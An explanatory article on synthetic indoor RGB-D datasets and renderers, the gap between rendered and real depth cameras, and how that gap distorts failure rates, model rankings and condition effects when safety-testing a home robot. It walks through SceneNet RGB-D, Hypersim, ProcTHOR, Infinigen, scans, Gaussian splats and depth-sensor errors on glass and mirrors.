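# Synthetic indoor RGB-D data and the gap to real cameras in vision safety testing

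## Rendered rooms, depth cameras and what a safety test asks of them

Synthetic indoor RGB-D data consists of computer-rendered images of rooms in which each pixel has a recorded distance from the camera and, usually, the name of the object it shows. Researchers use these images to train vision models and to find out how the models fail before a robot or camera system enters a real home. Rendered rooms differ from camera footage because surfaces look different, real depth sensors make errors, and real homes contain things that nobody thought to model. A failure rate measured in rendered rooms can therefore be too low or too high, and a comparison of two models there can rank the worse one first.

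Suppose a home robot that carries cups and laundry must stop before it hits a low glass-topped table in the living room. Its makers have run thousands of approaches to such tables in rendered living rooms, where the robot nearly always stops, and a few dozen in real ones. A safety test has to estimate how often the robot will hit the table in a customer's home.

This robot is invented, but the product category exists. Tau Robotics has a pilot program in which some San Francisco residents can hire a humanoid robot to clean their home for $30 an hour, with technicians supervising it remotely, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The makers rely on rendered rooms to save money, which is also common. In research on robot arms, people typically compare two control programs with only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation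 with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). That is very few for a safety claim, because a robot that passes all 20 of its trials could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Colour plus distance

An ordinary colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. An RGB-D image adds a fourth, the depth, which is the distance to whatever surface the pixel shows. With the depth *z* and the camera's geometry, software can work out where that surface lies in the room. If *f* is the focal length in pixels and (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ) the centre of the image, then a pixel at (*u*, *v*) corresponds to the point

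*X* = (*u* − *c*ₓ) *z* / *f*,  *Y* = (*v* − *c*ᵧ) *z* / *f*,  *Z* = *z*.

Doing this for every pixel yields a point cloud, a set of 3D points that traces the visible surfaces. A robot can mark the locations of these points as occupied and plan its path around them. It will therefore map an obstacle in the wrong place if *z* is wrong, or leave it out if *z* is missing.

*A survey on RGB-D datasets* (Lopes, Souza and Pedrini, 2022) sorts depth sensors into four groups. Structured-light sensors project a pattern and triangulate from where it lands. Time-of-flight sensors time the return of emitted light, lidar does the same with laser beams, and stereo systems match points between two or more cameras. All four need light to come back from the surface, but much of the light that meets glass goes through it. Laser beams may pass through a pane, which leaves the obstacle out of the robot's map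 (Guo, Lin and colleagues, *GlassGuard*, 2026). Hopkins, Murali and colleagues had to fill in regions that glass left empty in a small indoor drone's depth map (*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, 2025). Cameras are little better at detecting glass because it has few visible features of its own. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) describes both laser and camera measurements of glass as noisy or invalid.

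Guo and colleagues study glass walls and windows, but their definition of a correct map also applies to the glass table. It divides the room into small cubes. The safety condition is that every cube containing glass must count as occupied, and the usability condition is that every cube containing no surface must count as free. A robot that stops for a nonexistent table violates the usability condition but hurts nobody. Anyone who quotes a "failure rate" for the home robot therefore has to say which condition they mean. Here, a failure is an approach to the glass table in which the robot does not stop in time.

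### What rendering supplies

Rendering computes an image from a description of a scene, which includes the shapes, their materials, the lights and a virtual camera. One common method, path tracing, follows rays from the camera through each pixel into the room as they bounce between surfaces, and averages the light that arrives along many such paths. Video games mostly use a faster method that works out which pixels each shape covers.

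Synthetic data here means images and labels that a program computes from a digital scene, without a camera. To colour each pixel, the program has to find the nearest surface behind it, so it can also record how far away that surface is and which object it belongs to. The distances form the depth image, and the objects give a label for every pixel. If the edge of a glass table is 1.42 metres away in the scene file, the depth image contains 1.42 metres, however transparent the glass is, unless the programmer has told the depth calculation to ignore transparent objects.

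For many tasks, per-pixel labels are "difficult or impossible" to get from real images, according to Roberts, Ramapuram and colleagues (2020), who built *Hypersim*, a collection of rendered interiors. A person has to outline the objects in every photograph. Depth comes from an imperfect sensor, and checking its readings requires a more accurate instrument in the same room. Some quantities, such as how much of a pixel's brightness comes from the paint and how much from the lamp, do not appear separately in a photograph. In a digital scene, a person still has to name the objects, but only once, and the program then applies the names to every view.

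Real indoor RGB-D collections were small when *Physically-Based Rendering for Indoor Scene Understanding Using Convolutional Neural Networks* appeared in 2016. One widely used set held just 1,449 images. Rendering offers both volume and control, and control matters more for testing. A tester can dim the lamps in a rendered room while keeping every object and camera position exactly the same, which is hard to do in a real living room.

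### The gap, and two kinds of unfamiliar input

A domain gap is a difference between two sources of data, here rendered and real rooms, that changes how a model performs on them. Its size depends on the model and the task as well as on the pictures. Rendered carpet may look fake to any person but make no difference to a model that ignores carpet, while exact depth on a glass table looks reasonable on a screen but may be the only reason a robot stops. One way to narrow the gap is sensor simulation, in which a program computes the faulty depth that a particular camera would deliver.

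Statisticians describe such differences with probability distributions. Let *X* be the sensor data and *Y* the correct answer, such as "table" or "free floor". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever its joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) differs from that of the training data. In covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes but *P*(*Y* | *X*) does not, so the inputs look different while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A model trained on daylit living rooms faces this shift when it must recognise the same furniture by the light of one lamp.

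*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were absent from training. A robot trained only in rooms without baby gates meets this shift when it first encounters one. Semantic shift can occur together with a change in conditions, as when the baby gate is in the dark, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. It also uses driving examples to explain why each should be detected. When a new category appears, the system needs to recognise that the object belongs to none of its known classes. When familiar objects appear in unusual conditions, the known classes still apply but performance may drop.

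If the training rooms had only wooden tables, a glass table is a covariate shift when the model's list of answers has one entry, "table", for all of them, because only the appearance and measurement change. It is a semantic shift when the list has separate entries by material and "glass table" was absent. Even the first case can break the strict definition of covariate shift, which requires *P*(*Y* | *X*) to stay the same. The depth image of a carpet seen through glass can be almost identical to that of bare carpet. In the rendered training rooms that pattern always meant free floor, but in a real home it sometimes means a table, so *P*(*Y* | *X*) has changed. A looser definition fits cameras better, in which covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or how a sensor measures them while the things to recognise stay the same.

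Out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour is whatever the system does with either sort of input. It may cope, or it may drive on at full speed with high confidence, which is the behaviour that is most important for a safety test to find. Many systems include an OOD detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is so that the robot can stop or ask for help above some threshold. What should trigger the detector is partly a matter of choice. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes detecting new classes as the usual aim of such methods, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explicitly counts images that look different but show known classes as familiar. By that definition, the detector should not trigger in a dim but ordinary living room, though the robot's makers might want it to if the robot hits things in dim rooms.

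### Which side is rendered

People say that a system "uses synthetic data" without specifying whether they mean for training or for testing. The two uses carry different risks. A system can be trained on real or synthetic data and tested on either, which gives four combinations.

| Trained on | Tested on | What happens with the glass table |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered rooms | Rendered rooms | The robot learned from exact depth and faces exact depth again, so the test cannot expose the reliance on it |
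| Rendered rooms | Real rooms | The makers see directly how much of the learned skill survives a real sensor |
| Real rooms | Rendered rooms | Exact depth can hide real failures, and unfamiliar-looking images can cause failures that no real room would |
| Real rooms | Real rooms | No rendering is involved, but trials are few and expensive |

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, cover most of this table for robot arms. Most earlier simulation benchmarks used simulation for both training and testing. Work on "sim-to-real" transfer trains in simulation and tests on hardware. Li and colleagues do the reverse and use a simulator to test control programs trained on real data.

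Detectors are often trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images. *Synthesizing Training Data for Object Detection in Indoor Scenes* (2017) adds synthetic images to different fractions of a real training set. In one experiment, the detectors train on half of a synthetic set and are tested on the other half. Testing in a real flat still leaves a gap, because the makers' test flat differs from the customer's.

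### What the scores measure

Three scores recur in work on indoor vision. Mean average precision (mAP) scores object detectors from 0 to 100. For each kind of object, it averages the fraction of detections that are correct as the detector finds more of the true objects, and then it averages the results over all kinds. Absolute relative error (AbsRel) measures the size of the depth error as a fraction of the true depth, averaged over pixels, so an estimate of 2.2 metres for a wall at 2 metres contributes 0.1. AUROC measures how well out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, with 0.5 as chance. Yang and colleagues describe it equivalently as the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the alarm threshold varies.

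None of these metrics counts collisions. Suppose the glass table fills 1% of an image and stands 1.5 metres away, but the depth estimate for its pixels is 3 metres, the distance to the floor seen through the glass. If every other pixel is perfect, the table's pixels each have a relative error of 1, the rest have 0, and AbsRel for the image is 0.01. That is a very good score, even though a robot relying on this estimate would hit the table.

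### Three quantities a test may be after

The makers might want an absolute failure rate, meaning the number of approaches out of 100 that end in a collision. They need it to decide whether to sell the robot at all. Even a small rate can matter. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Many simulated tests do not try to measure this rate. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), for instance, designed the tests in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* to expose failures, and say outright that the results do not reflect real-world rates.

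Often the makers only need to choose which of two vision models to ship, so they need to know how the two rank. Li and colleagues want a control program that beats another on the real robot to beat it in their simulator too, but they do not ask for a one-to-one copy of real behaviour. Or an engineer deciding whether to fit the robot with a lamp may need to know how many more collisions happen when the room goes dark and everything else stays the same. Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) test tabletop robots this way in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, editing one defect at a time into a reconstructed background while keeping the robot, the objects and the starting conditions fixed. They also insist that error in the absolute rate and agreement in the ranking are distinct outcomes, and that neither can substitute for the other.

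The table uses invented numbers to show how much these can differ. It gives collisions per 100 approaches to the glass table for two models. Model A relies mainly on depth from a sensor that emits its own light, and Model B relies mainly on colour.

| | Rendered, bright | Rendered, dim | Real, bright | Real, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 6 | 14 | 8 | 16 |

The rendered test gets A's absolute rate wrong by a factor of seven or more, and it ranks the models in the wrong order because exact depth made A look better than it is. But it correctly predicts that dimming the room adds one collision for A and eight for B. An engineer who used the test only to study the lamp got a correct answer, though the rate and ranking would have badly misled the sales department.

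The rendered failure rate is *s*(*m*, *c*) = *r*(*m*, *c*) + *b*(*m*, *c*), where *r* is the real rate for model *m* under condition *c*, and *b* is the error that rendering introduces. The absolute rate is right only if *b* is near zero. The ranking of two models is correct if *b* is about the same for both, even when it is large, and the measured change between two conditions is correct if *b* is about the same under both. In the table, *b* varies by model and not by lighting. If a renderer left out the grain of a real camera in the dark, *b* would vary by lighting and not by model. The failure rates would then be accurate in bright rooms, but the measured effect of dimming would be much too small.

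Estimating *b* requires test results from both simulated and real rooms. The cleanest way to get them is to build a digital replica of a particular real room and run the same models through the same test in both. A common summary of the results is the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), the Pearson correlation across models between simulated and real scores. The SRCC reflects how models compare with each other, but it does not measure how far real scores are from simulated ones. If every model fails 20 percentage points more often in the real room than in the replica, the SRCC is still 1.

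The gap can also be a multiple instead of a fixed amount. If every real collision rate is four times the rendered one, a rise from 2 to 4 collisions per 100 approaches in the renderer corresponds to a real rise from 8 to 16. The rate doubles in both cases, but the increase is 2 collisions per 100 approaches in the renderer and 8 in reality. Whether an engineer should report the effect of a dark room as a ratio or a difference therefore depends on the kind of gap.

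## How a synthetic indoor RGB-D dataset is made

The error that rendering adds to a failure rate begins with the choices people make when building the data. They find 3D objects and materials, arrange them in a room, move a virtual camera through it, simulate the light, and export the depth, the labels and the camera's pose (its position and direction in each image). Where the rooms come from has the widest consequences. A program can scatter objects at random or furnish rooms by rules, artists can design each room, or somebody can scan real ones.

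### Random rooms: SceneNet RGB-D

For *SceneNet RGB-D*, McCormac, Handa and colleagues (2016) rendered 5 million training images from about 16,000 camera trajectories. The images are small by today's standards, at 320 by 240 pixels. But the team automated nearly every step and reported what went wrong, so the pipeline is easy to follow.

The objects came from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. Most models in such libraries have no stated real-world size, so the program looked up the range of heights for each kind of object in SUN RGB-D, a labelled collection of depth-camera images of real rooms, and picked a height at random from that range. Bedside lamps and floor lamps were in the same category, so a squat bedside lamp could be given a floor lamp's height and end up with dimensions closer to a refrigerator's. The program also matched SUN RGB-D's "box" to a ShapeNet category that consisted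 mainly of mailboxes, so the finished rooms contain many mailboxes. A vision model that estimates distance partly from the familiar size of objects may get the distance to a giant lamp wrong, and the test would then record a failure that a real lamp would not cause.

The program started each room from one of 57 layouts and chose kinds of object about as often as they occur in real rooms of that type. It then scattered the objects through the air and let a physics engine drop them for 60 simulated seconds. Every object weighed 10 kilograms. Few chairs landed upright until McCormac and colleagues moved each object's centre of gravity below its body. The engine also treated every object as a solid convex shape, which fills in the space between a table's legs, so a table could come to rest on a small object under its middle. The objects in the finished rooms don't pass through each other, but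 they lie in disorder. McCormac and colleagues thought this disorder might help a model learn because it makes the rooms hard to memorise, and they left open whether designed rooms would be better. The disorder is harder to defend in a test, because the home robot will mostly meet glass tables that stand on their own legs.

A physics simulation also generated the camera path. One simulated body carried the camera, a second marked the point it looked at, and random forces pushed both. The camera could start at any height in the room and never tilted sideways. Its motion was meant to resemble that of a handheld camera, whereas a household robot's camera usually stays at about the same height. A low robot's camera sees a glass tabletop almost edge-on, a view the simulated camera gets only by chance.

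The program placed one to five lamps of random colour and power, mostly in the upper half of the room, whether or not the room had a light fitting there. It then used photon mapping, which simulates photons leaving the lamps and stores where they land, then traces rays from the camera and looks up the stored light at each surface they meet. This method can reproduce the bright patterns that glass throws on nearby surfaces, but better images take longer to render. Each image took about 3 seconds, and the whole job took about a month on 4 to 12 graphics cards. Tracing fewer rays is faster but leaves errors in the image that do not resemble real camera noise.

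The program exported depth by sending a single ray through the centre of each pixel and recording its length up to the first surface. The colour image includes motion blur, but the depth image that goes with it is perfectly sharp, which a moving depth camera would not deliver. Ray length *d* also differs from the depth *z* that a point cloud calculation needs, because *z* runs straight ahead from the camera. If a pixel lies at a horizontal angle *a* and a vertical angle *b* from the centre of the view, then

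*d* = *z* √(1 + tan² *a* + tan² *b*).

The SceneNet RGB-D camera has a field of view of 60 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. In the corners of the image, where *a* is 30 degrees and *b* is 20 degrees, the straight-line distance *d* is 21% larger than the depth *z* along the camera's axis. Reading *d* as *z* would make a flat wall 2 metres away appear curved, with its corners at 2.42 metres.

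### Artists' rooms: Hypersim

Roberts and colleagues bought a commercial collection of 568 artist-made interiors. They dropped 107 because of licences, rendering faults or camera failures, which left 461. These scenes contain 127 objects on average, compared with 14 in ScanNet, a well-known collection of scanned rooms.

But the artists had built each room to look good from a few chosen positions. Roberts and colleagues describe many scenes as "staged", with realistic clutter in some parts and unrealistic emptiness in others. A camera placed at random would often have photographed bare walls. They instead gave each possible view a score,

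*v* = *t*^α *p*^β,

where *t* is the number of different triangles in view, *p* is the fraction of pixels that show any surface at all, and α and β set how much each counts. Starting from the artists' own camera positions, the program took random walks that favoured high scores. The trick works because modellers use many small triangles for a chair or a lamp and few for a wall. But a plain slab of glass needs only a dozen triangles, so a glass tabletop does almost nothing to attract this camera. The dataset may well contain fewer close views of such tables than a robot would get, and anyone testing for them should count before trusting an average score.

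The 77,400 images came from V-Ray, a commercial renderer. An average image took 20 minutes on a large cloud computer and cost $0.67, which brought the rendering bill to $51,000, against $6,000 for the scenes. A person then spent 48 minutes per scene, on average, naming the objects, and 88% of pixels ended up with a class label. Besides depth and labels, Hypersim splits each colour image into parts that fit together again exactly:

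colour = reflectance × illumination + residual.

Reflectance is the colour of the paint or fabric, illumination is the light that falls on it, and the residual contains whatever depends on the viewing angle, such as the shine on a glass table. A tester can use the residual to find pixels where glossy surfaces might confuse a model.

### Rooms from rules: ProcTHOR and Infinigen Indoors

For *ProcTHOR*, Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) generated ten thousand virtual homes in an hour on one workstation with four graphics cards. Their program draws a floor plan, divides it into rooms and furnishes them from a stock of 1,633 ready-made objects. Under its rules, for example, a fridge goes along a wall, a television does not go on the floor, and a dining table may come as a set with four chairs. The houses run in AI2-THOR, a simulator built on the Unity game engine. In small houses, one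 graphics card can produce about 1,400 images a second.

ProcTHOR is fast, but its lighting is simple, with one sun-like source and several bulb-like ones. Object variety is also limited, because all 10,000 houses draw on the same stock. The program can randomise materials, but only to ones that suit the object's category. Perhaps the most important choice for a safety test is that it keeps enough floor clear for a robot to cross every room without moving anything, so the houses never include a hallway blocked by a laundry basket, an ordinary sight in a real home.

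*Infinigen Indoors* (Raistrick, Mei and colleagues, 2024) creates every object from mathematical rules with adjustable parameters instead of drawing on a fixed stock of objects. The software runs in Blender, an open-source graphics program, and has 79 object generators and 30 material generators. A single table generator can produce any number of tables with different dimensions. These may not cover the tables people own, because a design that no generator can express will never appear.

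The user describes a good room as a set of constraints, such as "place chairs symmetrically around the table". A solver then looks for an arrangement with a low loss *l*, a number that is larger the worse the arrangement satisfies the constraints. At each step it proposes a random change, for instance adding a lamp or sliding a sofa along the wall. It accepts the move from arrangement *s* to *s′* with probability

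*p* = min[exp((*l*(*s*) − *l*(*s′*)) / τ), 1].

The solver always accepts a change that lowers the loss. The temperature τ, which falls from 0.25 to 0.001, determines how often it accepts one that raises the loss. If a change raises the loss by 0.1, the solver has a 67% chance of accepting it at the start and practically none at the end, so it can abandon a mediocre arrangement early on and settles on one later. It places large furniture first and small objects last.

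Raistrick and colleagues give several example constraints, including that vases must not overhang and that appliances need free space in front of them. These rules are sensible for furnishing a house, but a vase that overhangs the table's edge is the one a robot is most likely to knock over. By minimising the loss, the solver removes the arrangements a safety tester would want to see. The software makes it fairly easy to write other constraints, at about 15 lines of Python for a type of room, but someone still has to think of hazards such as the overhanging vase.

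Generation is also slow. In tests by Raistrick and colleagues, a scene took about 38 minutes on average with 5,000 solver steps. *Sceniris* (2025), which presents a faster generator, gives a lower figure of up to 10 minutes for a living room.

### Scanned rooms: Matterport3D and Habitat-GS

Scanning real buildings captures rooms as people actually furnished them. Matterport3D, released in 2017, covers 90 buildings with 194,400 RGB-D images, which software combined into 10,800 panoramas. According to *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* (2019), the camera recorded panoramas with depth from many positions in each home. Software aligned the resulting point clouds and joined them into a mesh, a surface made of triangles. Annotators then labeled 40 kinds of object in the mesh. A simulator can place a virtual camera anywhere in the mesh and render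 the view from there.

The carpet in such a scan looks real because its texture is a photograph of the carpet, which records the fabric and the light on it together. If the sun was shining through the window during the scan, the bright patch on the floor becomes part of the carpet's colour and stays there at simulated midnight. This is called baked-in lighting. Deitke and colleagues contrast their own houses with HM3D, a later collection of 1,000 scanned spaces whose lighting and textures can't be changed. A tester who wants to know how the home robot copes with a dim room could darken the whole picture, but it would still show a sunlit room, only darker.

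The mesh has holes because it contains only surfaces that the scanner measured. It has nothing behind a sofa that stood against the wall, and it may have nothing where the scanner's light went through glass. Raistrick and colleagues point out that depth sensors also have a limited range and give false readings at object edges. Even where the mesh is complete, it is coarse. *Dynamical Audio-Visual Navigation* (2022) gives Matterport3D's geometry as about 700 surface elements per square metre, or one for every 14 square centimetres, which is too coarse for the thin edge of a glass tabletop.

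Depth rendered from a scan therefore matches the mesh exactly but may not match the room. If the scanner missed a glass tabletop, the depth image shows the floor beneath it. Worse, a simulator that uses the same mesh to detect collisions will let the robot drive through the table and count the approach as a success. Hypersim's scenes at least include the glass surfaces.

Newer scans often use Gaussian splatting, which replaces the mesh with up to several million coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids. To colour a pixel, the renderer blends the ellipsoids along the line of sight from front to back,

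*C* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ αᵢ ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ₌₁…ᵢ₋₁₎ (1 − αⱼ),

where *c*ᵢ is the colour of the *i*-th ellipsoid and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. Because the colours can vary with the viewing angle, a splat can reproduce reflections that a mesh with one photograph glued to it cannot. Lighting is still baked in, as the colours come from photographs.

Depth is a weak point because a common method applies the same blending to distances. Suppose the ellipsoids for a glass tabletop 1.5 metres away have a combined opacity of 0.3, and the floor behind it is solid and 3 metres away. The blended depth is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.55 metres, but there is no surface at that distance.

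*Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds splats to Habitat, an open-source simulator for robot navigation. Since splats have no definite surface, Habitat-GS uses them only for what the robot sees, and a separate map of walkable floor determines where it can go. This is practical, but the picture and the collision test may not match at the glass table. Even if the picture looks real, a collision count is only as accurate as the floor map.

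Xia and colleagues asked 88 people to rank images by realism, and the splat images won 61.9% of their pairwise comparisons with images from HM3D meshes. The images showed different rooms, so the rooms may explain part of that preference. Not every splat is a scan. Of the 120 splat scenes in their navigation experiments, a fifth were reconstructions of real places and the rest came from InteriorGS, a public splat collection. Habitat-GS can also import scenes from generative AI tools.

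Splats can also be made from ordinary video, which is far cheaper than a professional scan. In *NVSim*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025) built them from images that a robot collected while driving around. The robot's camera faced forward and saw little of the floor, so the floor came out blurred and dotted with floating specks. They replaced it with a smooth background that keeps the floor's overall colour and broad texture. This is a serious limitation for testing whether a robot avoids phone cables, because smoothing can remove such small details. They also found the model's depth unreliable for detecting obstacles, because the background often stood in for plain surfaces, leaving empty space where those surfaces should have been.

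| Dataset or generator | Source of scenes | Size | Renderer | Depth | Licence or availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneNet RGB-D | Random objects dropped into 57 layouts | 5 million training images | Ray tracer with photon mapping | Exact ray length | Public download at release; paper names no licence |
| Hypersim | 461 artists' scenes | 77,400 images | V-Ray | Exact distance to the camera's optical centre | Images and code public; scene files cost about $6,000 |
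| ProcTHOR | Rules and 1,633 stock objects | Unlimited; sample of 10,000 houses | Unity, through AI2-THOR | Exact, from the game engine | Free code and objects |
| Infinigen Indoors | Rules for both objects and layout | Unlimited | Blender | Exact, from the generated mesh | Open source, BSD licence |
| Matterport3D | Scans of 90 buildings | 194,400 images | None for the originals; simulators render the mesh | Sensor readings in the originals; exact distance to the mesh in renders | Free, according to Raistrick and colleagues |
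| Habitat-GS | Splats from several sources | 120 scenes in its navigation experiments | Splat renderer inside Habitat | Estimated from splats | Open-source code |

### When a dataset disappears

*Semantic Scene Completion from a Single Depth Image* (2016) introduced SUNCG, a collection of 45,622 scenes that people had furnished by hand on Planner5D, an interior design website. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) describes SUNCG as the main synthetic dataset for indoor navigation at the time, but reports that its website was down and the data unavailable because of a "legal controversy". *3D Semantic Scene Completion* (2021) says that SUNCG is no longer available "due to copyright infringement", though this is the survey's description of the dispute, not a court's.

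After the withdrawal, only researchers who had kept a copy of SUNCG could still run experiments on it. *SG-VAE* (2019), which presents a method for generating rooms, leaves its SUNCG results out of the main paper because of the dispute. That experiment, run for the reviewers, used a local copy of the dataset, so readers without one could not repeat it. The same problem affected anything others had built from SUNCG, such as House3D, a simulator whose houses all came from it.

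*3D-FRONT* (2020) was partly an attempt to replace SUNCG, with layouts by professional designers instead of amateurs. Researchers can use a replacement for new work but not to check old results, because scores from models tested in different rooms are not comparable. If the home robot's makers had tested it in SUNCG houses, an outside inspector could not have rerun their test. Generators with an open licence are safer in this respect, because anyone can recreate the rooms if the testers publish the code version, settings and random seeds. Hypersim falls in between, because the finished images are public but testing a new camera height requires buying the scenes.

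### What current work uses

Recent projects tend to use generators. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Partially Observed Indoor Objects* (2026) names two that produce indoor scenes in quantity, Infinigen Indoors and DiffuScene. DiffuScene learns to arrange furniture from example rooms instead of following written rules. Users of a learned generator don't have to write constraints, but it will tend to omit whatever its examples left out. *Sceniris*, which uses Infinigen and ProcTHOR as baselines, is designed to generate 100 to 1,000 scenes a second. For scanned rooms, Xia and colleagues took their meshes from HM3D rather than the older Matterport3D.

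Some of the newest work combines human-designed scenes with rule-based placement. In *LychSim*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) take artists' scenes from the marketplace of Unreal Engine 5, another game engine, and use placement rules to alter and refill them. They can also import layouts from Infinigen. In their view, purely rule-based rooms lack the careful lighting and the odd, rare details of rooms designed by a person. Ten years earlier, McCormac and colleagues had similarly suggested that designed layouts with simulated clutter might combine the strengths of both approaches.

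Ma and colleagues also think vision models depend less on synthetic training data than they used to, because the models now learn much of what they need from ordinary images on the internet. They argue that simulation is still essential for testing models on out-of-distribution scenes. Their software can deliberately produce such scenes, using unusual camera angles, mostly hidden objects or many similar objects crowded together.

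## Why measured depth differs from rendered depth

Odd camera angles and crowded shelves make a rendered room harder for a vision model, but the room's depth image is usually still exact. A real depth camera calculates each distance from returning light, and several ordinary things in a home can spoil that measurement.

### How depth cameras measure distance

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and nearby objects shift more between the pictures than distant ones. Let the baseline *b* be the distance between the two lenses, with *f* again the focal length in pixels. A point at depth *z*, a distance *X* to the right of the left lens, appears *fX*/*z* pixels from the centre of the left image and *f*(*X* − *b*)/*z* pixels from the centre of the right one. The difference between these positions is the disparity *d*:

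*d* = *f b* / *z*,  so  *z* = *f b* / *d*.

With *f* = 600 pixels and *b* = 5 centimetres, a table edge 1 metre away shifts by 30 pixels, and an edge 4 metres away shifts by 7.5 pixels.

To use this formula, software first has to find the same point in both images, which is hard on a blank white wall where every patch looks like its neighbours. Active-stereo cameras get around this by projecting infrared dots onto the room and photographing them with two infrared cameras. Intel's RealSense D400 series works this way and has a separate colour camera. Structured-light cameras, such as Microsoft's first Kinect, need only one infrared camera because their software compares the camera's picture with a stored copy of the projected pattern instead of a second picture. *DepthSynth* (Planche, Wu and colleagues, 2017) explains that the same formula then applies, with *b* as the distance between projector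 and camera.

A time-of-flight camera can calculate depth as *z* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay before the light returns, so a timing error of only 67 trillionths of a second changes the measured depth by one centimetre. Many of these cameras vary the brightness of their light at a steady frequency *F* and measure the phase *φ* by which the returning light lags, rather than timing a pulse directly. The depth is then *z* = *cφ*/(4π*F*). At 20 megahertz the phase repeats every 7.5 metres, so a wall 8 metres away can appear to be half a metre away unless the camera combines several frequencies.

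The errors a simulator has to reproduce depend on the camera. In *Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) say that active stereo has finer spatial resolution than time-of-flight and is immune to multipath interference. This interference occurs when some of the light bounces off a second surface before returning to the camera. That light travels farther than the direct light, so a time-of-flight camera may place the corner of a room too far away.

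### Why stereo error grows with distance

Differentiating *z* = *f b* / *d* gives d*z*/d*d* = −*f b* / *d*² = −*z*² / (*f b*). For a small disparity error Δ*d*, the size of the depth error is therefore

Δ*z* ≈ *z*² Δ*d* / (*f b*).

If the camera above misjudges the disparity by a tenth of a pixel, its depth is off by about 3 millimetres at 1 metre and 53 millimetres at 4 metres. A longer baseline or more precise matching would reduce this error. Cameras interpolate between pixels to make matching more precise, because at 4 metres a whole pixel of disparity corresponds to about half a metre of depth.

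Measurements from a real Kinect also show the error growing with distance. Planche and colleagues compared their simulation with scans of a flat wall that another researcher, Landau, had taken at several distances. The simulated error grew slightly faster than the real one. They also plotted three published error formulas for the Kinect, which disagreed with one another. They point out that such formulas depend on the sensor and surroundings in which the measurements were made. The home robot's makers would do better to measure their own camera, which takes little more than a flat wall and a tape measure.

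Measuring a flat wall won't reveal the much larger error at the glass table. The error formula assumes that the software has matched the right point and only slightly misjudged its position. If the tabletop is 1.5 metres away and the floor seen through it is 3 metres away, their disparities are 20 and 10 pixels. Software that matches the dots on the floor overestimates the table's distance by 1.5 metres, while the formula predicts an error of 7.5 millimetres.

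### Where the readings fail indoors

A camera that projects dots onto the glass table may measure the floor behind the glass, or it may report nothing because the faint reflections are mixed together confusingly. A time-of-flight camera that receives light from both the glass and the floor can combine the two signals into a distance in between. A robot's software can treat a missing reading as unknown space and slow down, but it has no reason to slow down when the camera returns a clean reading of the floor.

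In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two depth cameras in rooms with a lot of glass. An Orbbec camera, which projects infrared light, left large holes at glass walls, windows and mirrors. A ZED camera, which uses ordinary stereo without a projector, failed almost entirely in an aquarium tunnel.

A mirror reflects most of the projected dots away from the camera. When the camera does find a match, it may be matching the reflection, in which case the depth image shows a second room behind the wall. A robot facing a mirror 2 metres away can measure its own reflection at 4 metres and treat all the space up to that point as free.

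Black rubber and dark fabric may absorb too much of the light, while polished metal reflects it in one direction, usually away from the camera. *PRISM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes robot experiments in which a RealSense camera's depth image of a metal drinks can is missing the middle of the can and shows only fragments of its outline.

Depth measurements are less reliable at object edges, even on matte surfaces. The projector and camera look past an edge from different positions, so the camera sees a strip of background that the projector cannot light. If the edge is at distance *z*₁ and the background at *z*₂, the strip is *b*(*z*₂ − *z*₁)/*z*₁ wide, where *b* is the baseline between the projector and camera. With a 5-centimetre baseline, a table edge 1.5 metres away and a wall at 3 metres, the projector's dots miss a strip of wall 5 centimetres wide. The matching software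 also compares blocks of pixels, and a block that straddles the edge contains two distances, which can produce false points in the air between the table and the wall.

Sunlight contains infrared light that can hide the projected dots. Zhang and colleagues treat background light as negligible because there is little infrared indoors and the cameras filter out most other light. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory table but less so for a living-room carpet in direct sun.

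Surfaces seen at a shallow angle are also hard to measure, because the pattern stretches and little of its light comes back. Planche and colleagues found that most of the depth was missing from Kinect scans of a flat surface tilted by more than about 70 degrees. A camera mounted 30 centimetres above the floor views the carpet 1 metre ahead at about 73 degrees from the perpendicular, so a low robot may lose depth on ordinary floor.

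### Adding random noise and holes

The simplest sensor simulation adds random noise to the exact depth image and deletes some pixels. Liang and colleagues made one such baseline by deleting 5 to 15% of pixels at random, eroding object edges and tuning the noise to match the size of the errors in their real data.

Deleting random pixels from a rendered depth image puts the holes in the wrong places. If 10% of all pixels are deleted this way, about 90% of a glass table remains, at almost its exact distance, and the robot stops. A real camera might lose the whole table and hardly any of the carpet, in which case the robot hits the table. The two depth images can still have the same share of holes and the same average noise.

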